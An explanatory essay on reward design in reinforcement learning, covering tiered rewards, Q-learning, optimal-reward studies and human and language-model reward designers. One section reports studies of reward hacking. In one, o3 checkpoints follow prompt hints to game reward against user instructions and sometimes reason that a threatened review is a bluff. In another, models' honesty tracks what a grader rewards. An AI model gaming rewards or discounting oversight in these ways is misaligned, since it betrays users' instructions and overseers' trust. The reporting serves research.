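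Another fix is to use several rewards at once. For the two weekends, one reward could count nights out and the other nights in, and a plan would be acceptable if it scored at least 1 on both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of policies that assign one action to each state. An ordinary agent maximises a single reward, so it would need a different learning method to use several.

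### Rewards that are easy to read

A linear program may return a different number for every action in every state, which is hard for a person to check. In the doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) looks for rewards that help the agent learn, that a person can understand, and that lead to a policy that is also optimal under the original reward.

The thesis measures how helpful a reward is by how far ahead an agent has to look before the right action appears better. In the student problem at γ = 0.9, studying in Class 1 looks worse than opening Facebook and then returning to study by 1 if the agent counts only the next reward, and by 2.8 if it counts two. Studying looks better, by 6.9, only when the agent counts three. Potential-based shaping with the optimal values makes the right action look better from the first reward on, but it assigns a number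 to almost every action.

Devidze's first method, ExpRD, limits the number of states that may have a reward. It adds these states one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the measure over several horizons. Linear conditions require every wrong action in a state to be worse than the right one by at least the smallest such gap in that state under the original reward.

Devidze tested the method on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, where the original reward was 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, five important cells, such as doorways, got hand-picked rewards of +1 for the right action and −1 for the others. Agents trained on these rewards learned a poor policy. They no longer did so when ExpRD calculated the values for the same five cells, which shows that a person can choose suitable cells but give them unsuitable values. ExpRD did about as well with only three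 cells, which it chose itself.

In a second task, the agent moves along a line, picks up a key and then goes to the goal. The state records whether the agent has the key, so the designer can reward picking it up only when the agent doesn't already have it. ExpRD gave that action a high reward.

Two later methods in the thesis change the rewards during training. ExpAdaRD recalculates them to suit the mistakes in the agent's current policy. ExploRS needs no expert, and the agent learns its own rewards, along with a bonus for exploring. Devidze warns that changing rewards could make learning unstable. He uses a small number of rewards, or a simple structure such as a tree, as a proxy for how easy the rewards are to understand, and leaves experiments with human learners to future work.

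### When the environment or the policy is unknown

ExpRD and the linear program both need the transition probabilities and a good policy, and a designer often has neither. For example, suppose the designer sets R = 10 and p = 2, below the limit of 3.11. If the student actually always wakes up in time for Class 3, the limit is 1, and going out for ever is worth 20, twice as much as passing. Abel and colleagues show that a designer can solve for one reward across several known environments, but that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and none that works in both.

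A more basic objection is that the calculation requires a good policy, which a designer could often give to the agent directly. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, call it circular to design rewards from an optimal value function, since someone must first solve the problem with another reward. The calculation still makes sense when a teacher knows the answer and a pupil must learn it, which is one of the uses Devidze has in mind. It doesn't help people who use reinforcement learning because nobody knows a good policy.

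A designer may still know which outcomes are good. In the student problem, a night out leads at best straight back to Class 3, so a pub reward below (1 − γ)R is safe whatever the probabilities. Below this limit, an endless series of nights out is worth less than passing once. The original pub reward of 1 equals the limit.

Zhou and colleagues turn this kind of bound into a general rule. They sort the states into obstacles, background and goals, and end the task at an obstacle or a goal. The rewards, which depend only on the state, must satisfy

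r_obstacle < r_background/(1−γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the value of staying in the background forever. Delaying arrival at the goal from step t to step t + 1 changes the return by γᵗ[r_background − (1−γ)r_goal], which is negative under the rule. Delaying an obstacle raises the return for the same reason. An optimal policy is therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning that any policy more likely to have reached the goal by some step, or less likely to have hit an obstacle by then, must do worse on one of these two measures at some step.

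For the student at γ = 0.9, the designer could give −1 for every step in class or on Facebook, 0 for passing and −11 for falling asleep. The student then passes as soon as she can, and the designer doesn't need to know what happens after a night out.

Rewards in the right order can still lead to a bad policy. On the four-by-three grid, with lava in place of the fire, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards that ranked lava below background and background below the goal. Of these, 90.5% led to a Pareto-dominated policy. One bad choice was −1 for lava, −0.9 for background and 0 for the goal. Wandering for ever is then worth −9, so the agent loses less by ending the episode in the lava, just as the robot that loses 2 on every step does by entering the red square.

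The rule doesn't settle trade-offs, such as whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal justifies an 8% higher risk of lava. If every route to the goal carries some risk, staying safely in place is also Pareto-optimal, and a large enough penalty for lava makes it the best policy.

With more than three tiers, numbered from worst to best, the rewards must satisfy

r₁ < r₂/(1−γ) < r₃/(1−γ)² < … < r_k/(1−γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

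Zhou and colleagues give the top tier a reward of 0 and calculate each lower tier's reward by dividing the one above it by 1 − γ and subtracting a small constant. With γ = 0.9 and a constant of 0.1, the rewards for six tiers are 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1, −111.1 and −1,111.1. The agent moves up a tier as soon as it can and avoids falling back.

This works well if each tier lies on the way to the next, but it can send the agent into a dead end. Suppose an agent is in a state with reward −1.1, one step from a subgoal with reward −0.1 and two steps from the real goal, and can never leave the subgoal once it enters. The return is −1.1 − 0.9 = −2.0 for entering the subgoal and −1.1 − 0.99 = −2.09 for going to the goal, so the agent chooses the subgoal and never reaches the goal. The designer can calculate the rewards without the transition probabilities, but does need to know that the tiers contain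 no such dead ends.

The gaps between tiers also become too large for a computer to handle well. With nine tiers, γ = 0.99 and a constant of 5, the lowest reward is about −5 × 10¹⁴. Neural-network agents usually learn better from rewards of moderate size, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled them to between −1 and 0. The second-best tier then differs from the goal by only about 10⁻¹⁴. They reduced the problem by training at γ = 0.5, where the lowest of the nine rewards is −1,275, but the effective horizon is then two steps. Even so, on a grid with four rooms, agents did best with five tiers and worse with seven and nine.

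## Does a learning agent end up doing what its rewards make best?

The optimal policies so far came from solving the Bellman equations, which requires knowing where each action leads. A learning agent has to find that out by acting. Even with the right rewards, it may not learn the best policy, because the payoff is hard to find or training ends too soon. It can also learn behaviour that earns the most reward in training but goes wrong afterwards.

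### Q-learning, one pass at a time

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way to a target, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state, or the reward alone if the episode is over:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × target

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the student starts with every estimate at 0, with γ = 1 and α = 1/2, and studies straight through the three classes several times. Her estimates for studying change like this:

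| Passes so far | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 3.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 6.19 | 9.69 |
| True value | 6 | 8 | 10 |

On the first pass, the reward of 10 affects only Class 3, because the student's estimate for the next class was still 0 when she updated Classes 1 and 2. The reward reaches Class 2 on the second pass and Class 1 on the third. In a course of ten classes, it would take ten passes to reach the first. The penalty for studying is immediate, so she learns it on the first try, and studying in Classes 1 and 2 looks worse to her after the first pass than it did before.

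If she always picks the action with the higher estimate, she never passes again. In Class 2 her estimate is now −1 for studying and 0 for sleeping, so she sleeps. Sleeping gives 0, so its estimate stays at 0 and she sleeps every time. Studying once more in Class 2 would have corrected the mistake, because she now values Class 3 at 5 and her estimate for studying would rise to 1.

The usual remedy is to take a random action with a small probability ε. At ε = 0.1, the student studies in Class 2 on 5% of her visits, so the correction takes 20 visits on average. In a finite problem, Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably over time. The student therefore eventually learns what her rewards make best, but a designer may have to stop training long before then.

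A quicker way to spread the reward is to wait until the episode ends and use the whole return as the target. After one straight pass, the student's estimates for studying would be 3, 4 and 5, and she would study in every class. But useless actions before a success also get credit. If she had opened Facebook once and closed it before studying, the return from opening Facebook would be 5, and its estimate would rise to 2.5, almost as high as the 3 for studying.

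*EduGym* (Moerland, Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues, 2023), a set of small teaching environments, isolates this trade-off in a student problem called Study. Each day of a semester, the student studies, sleeps, goes out or does something irrelevant. Studying adds knowledge only on lecture days, sleeping restores energy and going out uses it up. Passing the exam requires enough knowledge and energy and gives a reward of 10, but every action also gives a random reward. Agents that learn from whole episodes solve the task soon after their first success but struggle to drop the useless actions. One-step learners start more slowly but are better at dropping them.

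### Finding the reward in the first place

Both kinds of update need a first success. A student who acts at random passes Silver's course in about 38% of episodes, so she soon succeeds. If the course had ten classes and she had a 50% chance of leaving for good at each one, she would pass about once in 1,024 episodes. A student who learns as she goes may pass even less often, because she soon learns from the penalties to prefer leaving.

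A small reward nearby can make a large one much harder to find. A standard test, which Malcolm Strens used in 2000, is a chain of five states. Going forward gives 0 until the last state, where it gives 10 on every step. Going back gives 2 and returns the agent to the start. Without the random slips in the original, and with γ = 0.9, always going forward has a discounted return of 65.6 from the start, compared with 20 for always going back.

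An agent that acts at random gets the 2 as soon as it goes back, but to get the 10 it needs five forward moves in a row, and the chance of that is 1 in 32. Once it has learned to prefer going back in all five states, an agent with ε = 0.1 moves forward only 5% of the time, and the chance of five forward moves in a row falls to about 1 in 3.2 million. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies an agent explores first can determine the solution it learns.

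In the chain, the main difficulty is reaching the reward at all, while Study tests whether the agent can tell which of many earlier actions earned it. The chain inspired Moerland and colleagues to create another environment, Boulder, in which a climber must choose the right grip at every height and falls to the ground after a wrong one. The only reward is 1 at the top. With N grips and a height of H, random climbing takes on the order of N^H steps to reach the top.

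Q-learning with occasional random actions eventually learned to climb a boulder of height 10, but failed to learn to climb one of height 30 within 20,000 steps. Adding a reward for novelty made it succeed at height 30, but not at 100. Only a method that returns to promising states and explores from there reached the top of the highest boulder.

### Rewards with the same best policy and different learning speeds

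A designer can also make learning faster by changing the reward values without changing the best policy. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured the size of this effect on the small grid with a goal and lava. They fixed a target policy and drew about 10 million random reward functions, with a reward between −1 and 1 for each state. Only about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal. They trained Q-learning agents on each of those 5,000 for 10,000 steps and counted the steps on which the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. The counts varied widely from one reward function to another.

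One explanation is the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. In the student problem at γ = 1, the gap is 8 in Class 2 but only 0.6 in Class 3, where the alternative to studying is the pub. Suppose the student has learned the true values in Class 3, 10 for studying and 9.4 for the pub, and then a pub visit leads straight back to Class 3. The target is the pub's reward of 1 plus Class 3's value of 10, or 11. At a learning rate of 1/2, her estimate for the pub rises to 10.2, so she now prefers it to studying.

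With a lower learning rate of 0.1, she would need five such nights in a row to make the same mistake, but she would also learn everything else more slowly. The designer could instead lower the pub reward from 1 to 0, which keeps the optimal policy the same and widens the gap to 1.6. Even the luckiest night out then has a target of 10, so luck alone can't lift the pub's estimate above the true value of studying.

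Sowerby and colleagues also use a measure they call the subjective discount, which is the lowest value to which a designer could reduce the discount factor γ without changing the optimal policy at any point on the way. For Silver's student it is about 0.401. A low subjective discount means that the benefits of the right actions come soon, and in the grid experiment it was correlated with fast learning, though not perfectly. Their linear program searches for rewards with a large action gap at both the real and the subjective discount. For the grid it produced −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava. Over 100,000 steps, agents with these rewards preferred the right action 88,364 times on average, compared with 83,666 for agents with the usual −0.04, 1 and −1. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than the lowest possible one.

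They draw three pieces of advice from experiments on a row of 60 states with the goal at one end and γ = 0.95:

- Penalize steps. Agents learned faster with −1 per step than with a single reward of 1 at the goal.
- Make rewards for subgoals rise towards the goal. With a subgoal at every third state, rising rewards sped up learning. Giving every subgoal the same reward of −0.7, against −1 for ordinary states, made learning slower than having no subgoals at all.
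- Give every state its own reward only if the values are carefully chosen. One such set of rewards did well, while another with an action gap near zero did much worse.

The advice to penalize steps depends on the agent's starting estimates. The action gap is about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the penalty, but this twentyfold difference is only a matter of scale. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at the goal is equivalent to a fixed 1 at the start and a penalty of 0.05 per step, and multiplying that penalty by 20 doesn't change the behaviour of a Q-learner whose estimates all start at 0. Replacing the goal reward with a penalty does change how optimistic those estimates are. An estimate of 0 is too low for an agent that can expect a reward, but too high for one that can expect only penalties. Overestimates encourage exploration, so the second agent finds the goal sooner. By Wiewiora's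 equivalence result, an agent with the goal reward would explore the same way if its estimates started at 1.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) object more broadly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that most of the tests used one Q-learning algorithm with fixed settings, so fast learning may depend on the learner as well as the reward.

### When the true objective is a poor reward

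All of those rewards were required to have the right optimal policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped that requirement and asked which reward makes a limited learner score highest on the true objective. Their main example, Hungry-Thirsty, has these rules:

- The world is a six-by-six grid of four rooms, with gaps in the walls between them. Food is in one corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's whole life.
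- The agent can move, eat or drink. A move sometimes fails.
- Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty. It stops hunger for one step.
- Drinking works only at the water. Afterwards, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step.
- The true objective gives 1 point for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and nothing for water.

Water matters only because it allows the agent to eat, so the benefit of drinking is delayed and uncertain. The two corners are at least five moves apart, and an agent that drinks and walks straight to the food is still not thirsty when it arrives at most 59% of the time.

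Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each with one number for every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents used Q-learning with γ = 0.99 for 75,000 steps, and each reward function was paired with the learning and exploration rates that suited it best. A reward that was positive for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, the most direct copy of the objective, did very poorly. The best reward was this one:

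| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the rewards in the top row matter most. They make the benefit of drinking immediate, since drinking improves the reward on each step by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst, and performance peaked at a difference of 0.04. When the difference was too large, the agent avoided thirst but ate too rarely. With the best reward, an agent that stays at the water and never eats gets at best −0.01 per step, or −1 in total, so the bonus for drinking doesn't create a reward loop. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simple reward failed because it was never negative. The agents' estimates started close to 0, so negative rewards would have made the actions they had tried look worse than untried ones and pushed them to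 explore.

In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes held food only in the second half of its life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions made opening a box rewarding in itself. Agents with that reward practised opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps, so they had already learned how to do it when the food appeared.

The best reward also depends on how much time the agent has to learn. In his thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), Sorg let a Q-learning agent choose between worms, which are easy to find and score 0.04 each, and fish, which score 1. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. With the true scores as rewards, even after adding the most helpful constant to all of them, agents did better by fishing only if they ran for at least about 40,000 steps. A designed reward that strongly penalized eating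 worms lowered this threshold to 26,000 steps.

For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward penalized fish instead. The agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time to benefit from it afterwards. The same reward would steer an agent with a longer life away from the better food, so a designer who extends training may have to choose the rewards again. Booth and colleagues found that the best reward similarly depended on the learning rate and the discount factor in a 200-step version of Hungry-Thirsty, which they also used to study how experts choose rewards.

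These results are consistent with Q-learning's convergence, because an agent rewarded with the true objective would catch up if it could learn for long enough, apart from any effect of discounting. Finding a better reward also required simulating thousands of complete lives and scoring them on the true objective, so the method suits designers with a fast simulator.

### Making up for a short planning depth

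More experience doesn't help if the agent's limitation is permanent. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird learned how its actions worked and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. The worm could be up to eight steps away. If the bird planned only three steps ahead and the worm was farther away than that, it predicted a return of 0 for every action, so it moved at random.

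The designed reward added a bonus of 1 − 1/c, multiplied by a weight, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Before weighting, the bonus is 0.5 for repeating an action after two steps and 0.98 after 50. The bonus leads the bird to places it hasn't visited recently, which is a much better way to search than moving at random.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. The designed reward helped at intermediate depths, and in some cases did as well as planning two steps further with the true reward. It made no difference at depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan ignores all rewards. It also couldn't help from depth 8, because the bird could already plan as far as the worm.

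In a second experiment the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and didn't remember which corridors it had already checked. The results, over 200 trials of 200,000 steps, were:

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | 74.5 |
| Tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

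Rewarding the bird only for eating, which was what the designer wanted, worked far worse than moving at random, because the bird kept returning to a place it had already checked. The best reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. This reward is meant to change which behaviour is optimal, unlike potential-based shaping. It worked because it made up for the bird's missing memory, but the bird with a better memory still ate about 50% more worms.

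### The right reward and the wrong goal

Q-learning with a table treats every state separately, so the agent learns nothing about states it has never visited. A neural network generalizes across states, but it can do so wrongly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2022 in which an agent in a video game got a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it.

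The reward was correct, and the agent performed well in training. Changing the size of the reward wouldn't have helped, because running right and seeking the coin earned the same amount on every training level. Only levels with the coin in other places could have distinguished the two behaviours. The case shows that a correct reward and successful training don't guarantee the intended behaviour in new situations. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that the agent had anything like a desire to go right.

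### A language model that follows hints about reward

An agent can also learn to respond to information about the reward itself, but it doesn't have to. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, points out that an agent can learn actions that earn high reward without representing the concept of reward. In the extreme case, it memorizes a table of good actions, much like the student's table.

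*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) tested language models on the very simple task of outputting a number. The prompt contained a hint that giving an odd number, against the user's instructions, would earn reward. The "gaming rate" is the share of responses in which the model followed the hint. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training for capabilities, before any safety training, along with the released o3.

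The gaming rate rose during capabilities training. Across different wordings of the instructions, the late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3. It also followed hints about a "score" or "grade", but not about a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying any number that stood out. It followed the hint even when the hint was written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning if it did, didn't bring the rate to zero. It sometimes reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

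The hint was only text, and the model received no reward during the test. The experiment therefore measures how a trained model interprets conflicting information, and the post warns against assuming that the model believes everything in the prompt. The gaming rate also doesn't show why the model follows the hint. The model might pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious violation. The reply was that the model often reasons that nobody will catch it or that the developers intended the exploit, so its behaviour doesn't rule out such a goal.

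Højmark and colleagues tested the same trend without relying on hints in the prompt, which a model may not treat as reliable. They trained two copies of each saved version of o3 on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and a user or developer who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a copy's style follows the grader in both cases, the grader's preference drives it. The tendency to follow the grader grew from early to late capabilities training, while the models' preference between other authorities stayed close to zero.

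Honesty changed in a similar way. The late version's willingness to break an explicit promise depended far more on which behaviour it had learned the grader rewarded. These versions came from a single training run and had no safety training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to released models. But the result means that a good score on an honesty test can reflect what the model has learned about the grader, and the honesty may not last when the model treats a situation as ungraded.

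## How well do people and language models choose reward values?

In practice, few designers calculate their reward values. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They chose values, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the values. To see how well people do this, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people work on Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid where an agent must drink before it can eat.

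### Thirty practitioners and four numbers

The participants came from four US research universities, and more than half were PhD students. All had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, a discount factor and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained agents as they went and explained their thinking aloud. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

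The true objective was still to keep the agent fed for as many steps as possible, here out of 200. Food and water were in randomly chosen corners, and the rewards had to work for every layout. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

To judge the submitted rewards independently of any learning algorithm, Booth and colleagues solved for the best policy under each participant's reward and discount factor, then checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the true objective. It did for 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) when food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were in opposite corners, it did for only 14 (47%), so even an agent that learned perfectly from one of the other 16 would have done worse on the true objective.

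Participants could have avoided much of this trouble by using the true objective as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it. Instead, 97% of them added shaping.

Participants' comments suggest why so many rewards failed. While choosing numbers, 83% talked about how good or bad each state was. One participant gave −1 to being hungry and thirsty because it was the worst state, 1 to being neither because it was the best, and values in between to the other two. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the agent would spend longer in some states than in others. Booth and colleagues consider this confusion of reward with value the main cause of the invalid rewards.

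### Why one participant's agent never eats

Participant P25 ranked the states this way and decided that quenching thirst mattered more than satisfying hunger. The table gives P25's rewards. As an illustration, the last column shows how many steps, on average, the agent spends in each state on a successful trip from the water to the food and back. It uses the hardest layout on the four-by-four grid, where food and water are nine steps apart.

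| State | P25's reward | Steps per successful trip |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 9 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 10 |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 | 9 |

If drinking on every step keeps thirst away, an agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 per step. A successful trip earns 2.65 over 29 steps, or only 0.09 per step, because the agent walks back hungry and thirsty and loses 1 each time it moves. Thirst has a 10% chance of returning on each step, so 61% of trips fail because the agent gets thirsty again before it can eat and has to turn back. Including failed trips, the average is about −0.08 per step. The optimal policy is therefore to drink forever and stay hungry, even though P25 gave by far the highest reward for being fed.

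Lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.3 to 0 wouldn't be enough to make fetching food worthwhile. With the other three values unchanged, it would have to fall below about −0.32, because the agent loses so much reward on the walk back. Another participant noticed this effect in their own reward, where the penalty for being hungry and thirsty also applied while the agent was on its way to the water.

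Designers who noticed the problem didn't always avoid it. P23 warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water to collect it and not look for food. Yet P23 gave that state a reward of 0.5, with −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being fed but thirsty, and 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty. By the same calculation, fetching food from three steps away earns 0.62 per step, more than the 0.5 for staying at the water, but fetching it from nine steps away earns only 0.39. This agrees with the test by Booth and colleagues, in which P23's reward passed with food and water in adjacent corners and failed with them in opposite ones, so a designer who watched the agent only in the easier layout would have had no reason to change the reward.

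### Values tuned for one discount factor

Trial and error can also produce rewards that suit only the settings used in the trials. Booth and colleagues tested this with 5,196 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They built each function from four values, chosen from a list of nine between −1 and 1, and left out combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they changed the discount factor and ranked the functions again.

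They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a τ of 0.07. Ignoring ties, they put about 53.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 had a similar effect, with a τ of 0.11.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each score averages only ten agents. But the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents. One reward function gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Its agents were fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. This may be because a constant reward of −1 has a value of −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99, so estimates that start near 0 take much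 longer to settle at the higher discount factor. A designer who raises γ to make an agent more patient may therefore have to choose the rewards again.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. With the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0), in the same order as the table, agents using the neural-network method DDQN were fed for about 232,000 steps out of a million, while agents using another such method, A2C, were fed for 107 steps.

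The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20 discarded a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for about 138,000 steps and submitted one that kept them fed for about 1,000. This is a strict test, because a participant may have picked the reward that worked best with their own algorithm. But the result means that someone who reuses a published reward with a different learner can't assume it will still work. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn, so that researchers can compare algorithms on the first definition.

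### Rewards from a person watching the agent

People also judge one moment at a time when they give rewards live. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), trainers watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. The agent modeled what the trainer would reward in each state and planned to collect as much of that reward as possible.

People who train agents tend to give more reward than punishment. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including eight whose Tetris-playing agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

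This generosity creates reward loops. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every step towards a goal 19 steps away and nothing for a step back. At γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal has a return of 17.4, while stepping forward and back forever has a return of about 50. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so it walks to the goal.

Knox and Stone found this pattern with 42 trainers on a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They assigned each trainer an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal less often. Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83%) gave rewards that created at least one loop that would have kept an undiscounted agent from ever finishing. Even among trainers who punished more than they rewarded, half created such a loop.

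They draw two possible conclusions about how to choose γ. One is to make the agent myopic, so that it treats the human reward as a judgement of its last action, which is how trainers seem to intend it. Earlier projects had mostly moved in this direction, using discount factors well below the usual range without explaining why. The drawback is that the agent learns only which actions the trainer approves of, and the trainer has to teach it every step.

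The other option is to keep γ high and remove the penalty for finishing. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment, but sent agents that reached the goal back to the start to continue collecting rewards. In the illustration above, repeatedly walking to the goal is then worth 100, twice as much as the loop. In the experiment, success no longer fell as γ rose, except at γ = 1, and agents with γ = 0.99 did best.

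These far-sighted agents seemed to learn where the goal was as well as how to get there. Knox and Stone placed successfully trained agents in ten cells off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only 1 of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

But these agents recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large problem. When Knox and Stone used a planner that mostly updated nearby cells, the median agent took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70. They therefore advised using myopic agents in practical applications and keeping far-sighted ones for research.

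A low discount factor wouldn't fix P25's reward, though. Live trainers reward individual moves, so a myopic agent always has feedback to follow. P25's reward values depend only on hunger and thirst, so a myopic agent has no reason to prefer one direction until it is next to food or water.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

A person who can't tell whether four numbers are right may still know which of two recorded runs is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to score a proposed reward. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of runs. A program then calculates each run's return under the proposed reward and discount factor, and checks whether the returns put each pair of runs in the same order as the person did. The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is a version of Kendall's τ:

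σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate σ with a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A risky policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would prefer to stay parked. The other five of the six pairs are in the right order, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If the return for a crash were below −90, the risky policy would rank below staying parked and σ would be 1.

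The method requires a designer to compare the total rewards of different runs. Comparing a run spent drinking with one spent fetching distant food would have shown P25 the mistake without any training. The score also stays the same if the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number or adds potential-based shaping, as long as the compared runs start in the same way. But the method can reveal only faults that appear in the ranked runs. If none of them goes round a reward loop, a reward with a loop can still get a perfect score, so the runs need to show varied behaviour.

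Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of Hungry-Thirsty rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 runs, and asked which reward fitted the ranking better. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.2 to 2.0 with the coefficient and to 1.8 with the chart as well. The "expert" ranking came from the true objective, so it contained no human errors, and choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one.

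In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners had the harder job of tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. All of them could see the returns for 15 pairs of runs and which run the expert preferred, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the person tuning the weights had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time otherwise. Both averages are very uncertain because so few people took part (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Agents trained on the simulation's default reward landed on the pad 100% of the time. People who saw the coefficient did only slightly less tuning, changing the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

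Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a program choose the weights. The coefficient is hard to optimize because it jumps when pairs switch order, so they replaced each agreement or disagreement with a smooth function of the difference between the two returns. Using 148 comparisons by one person, the program produced Lunar Lander rewards that led to a 70% success rate. The standard method for learning rewards from preferences reached 50%, but the difference could be due to chance.

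The difference was clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the program learned from comparisons that favoured faster laps. It raised the weight on progress along the track from the default of 1.0 to 7.0, while the standard method lowered it to 0.5. The average lap took 271 seconds with a weight of 7.0, 276 with 1.0 and 278 with 0.5.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave them descriptions of small tasks, mostly from MiniGrid, and used PPO to train agents on the rewards they wrote. In the task DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. With only the reward for reaching the goal, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes at the end of training. Rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a single attempt raised this to 58.3%. Success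 rates varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 47 percentage points) that most agents must have learned the task either well or hardly at all.

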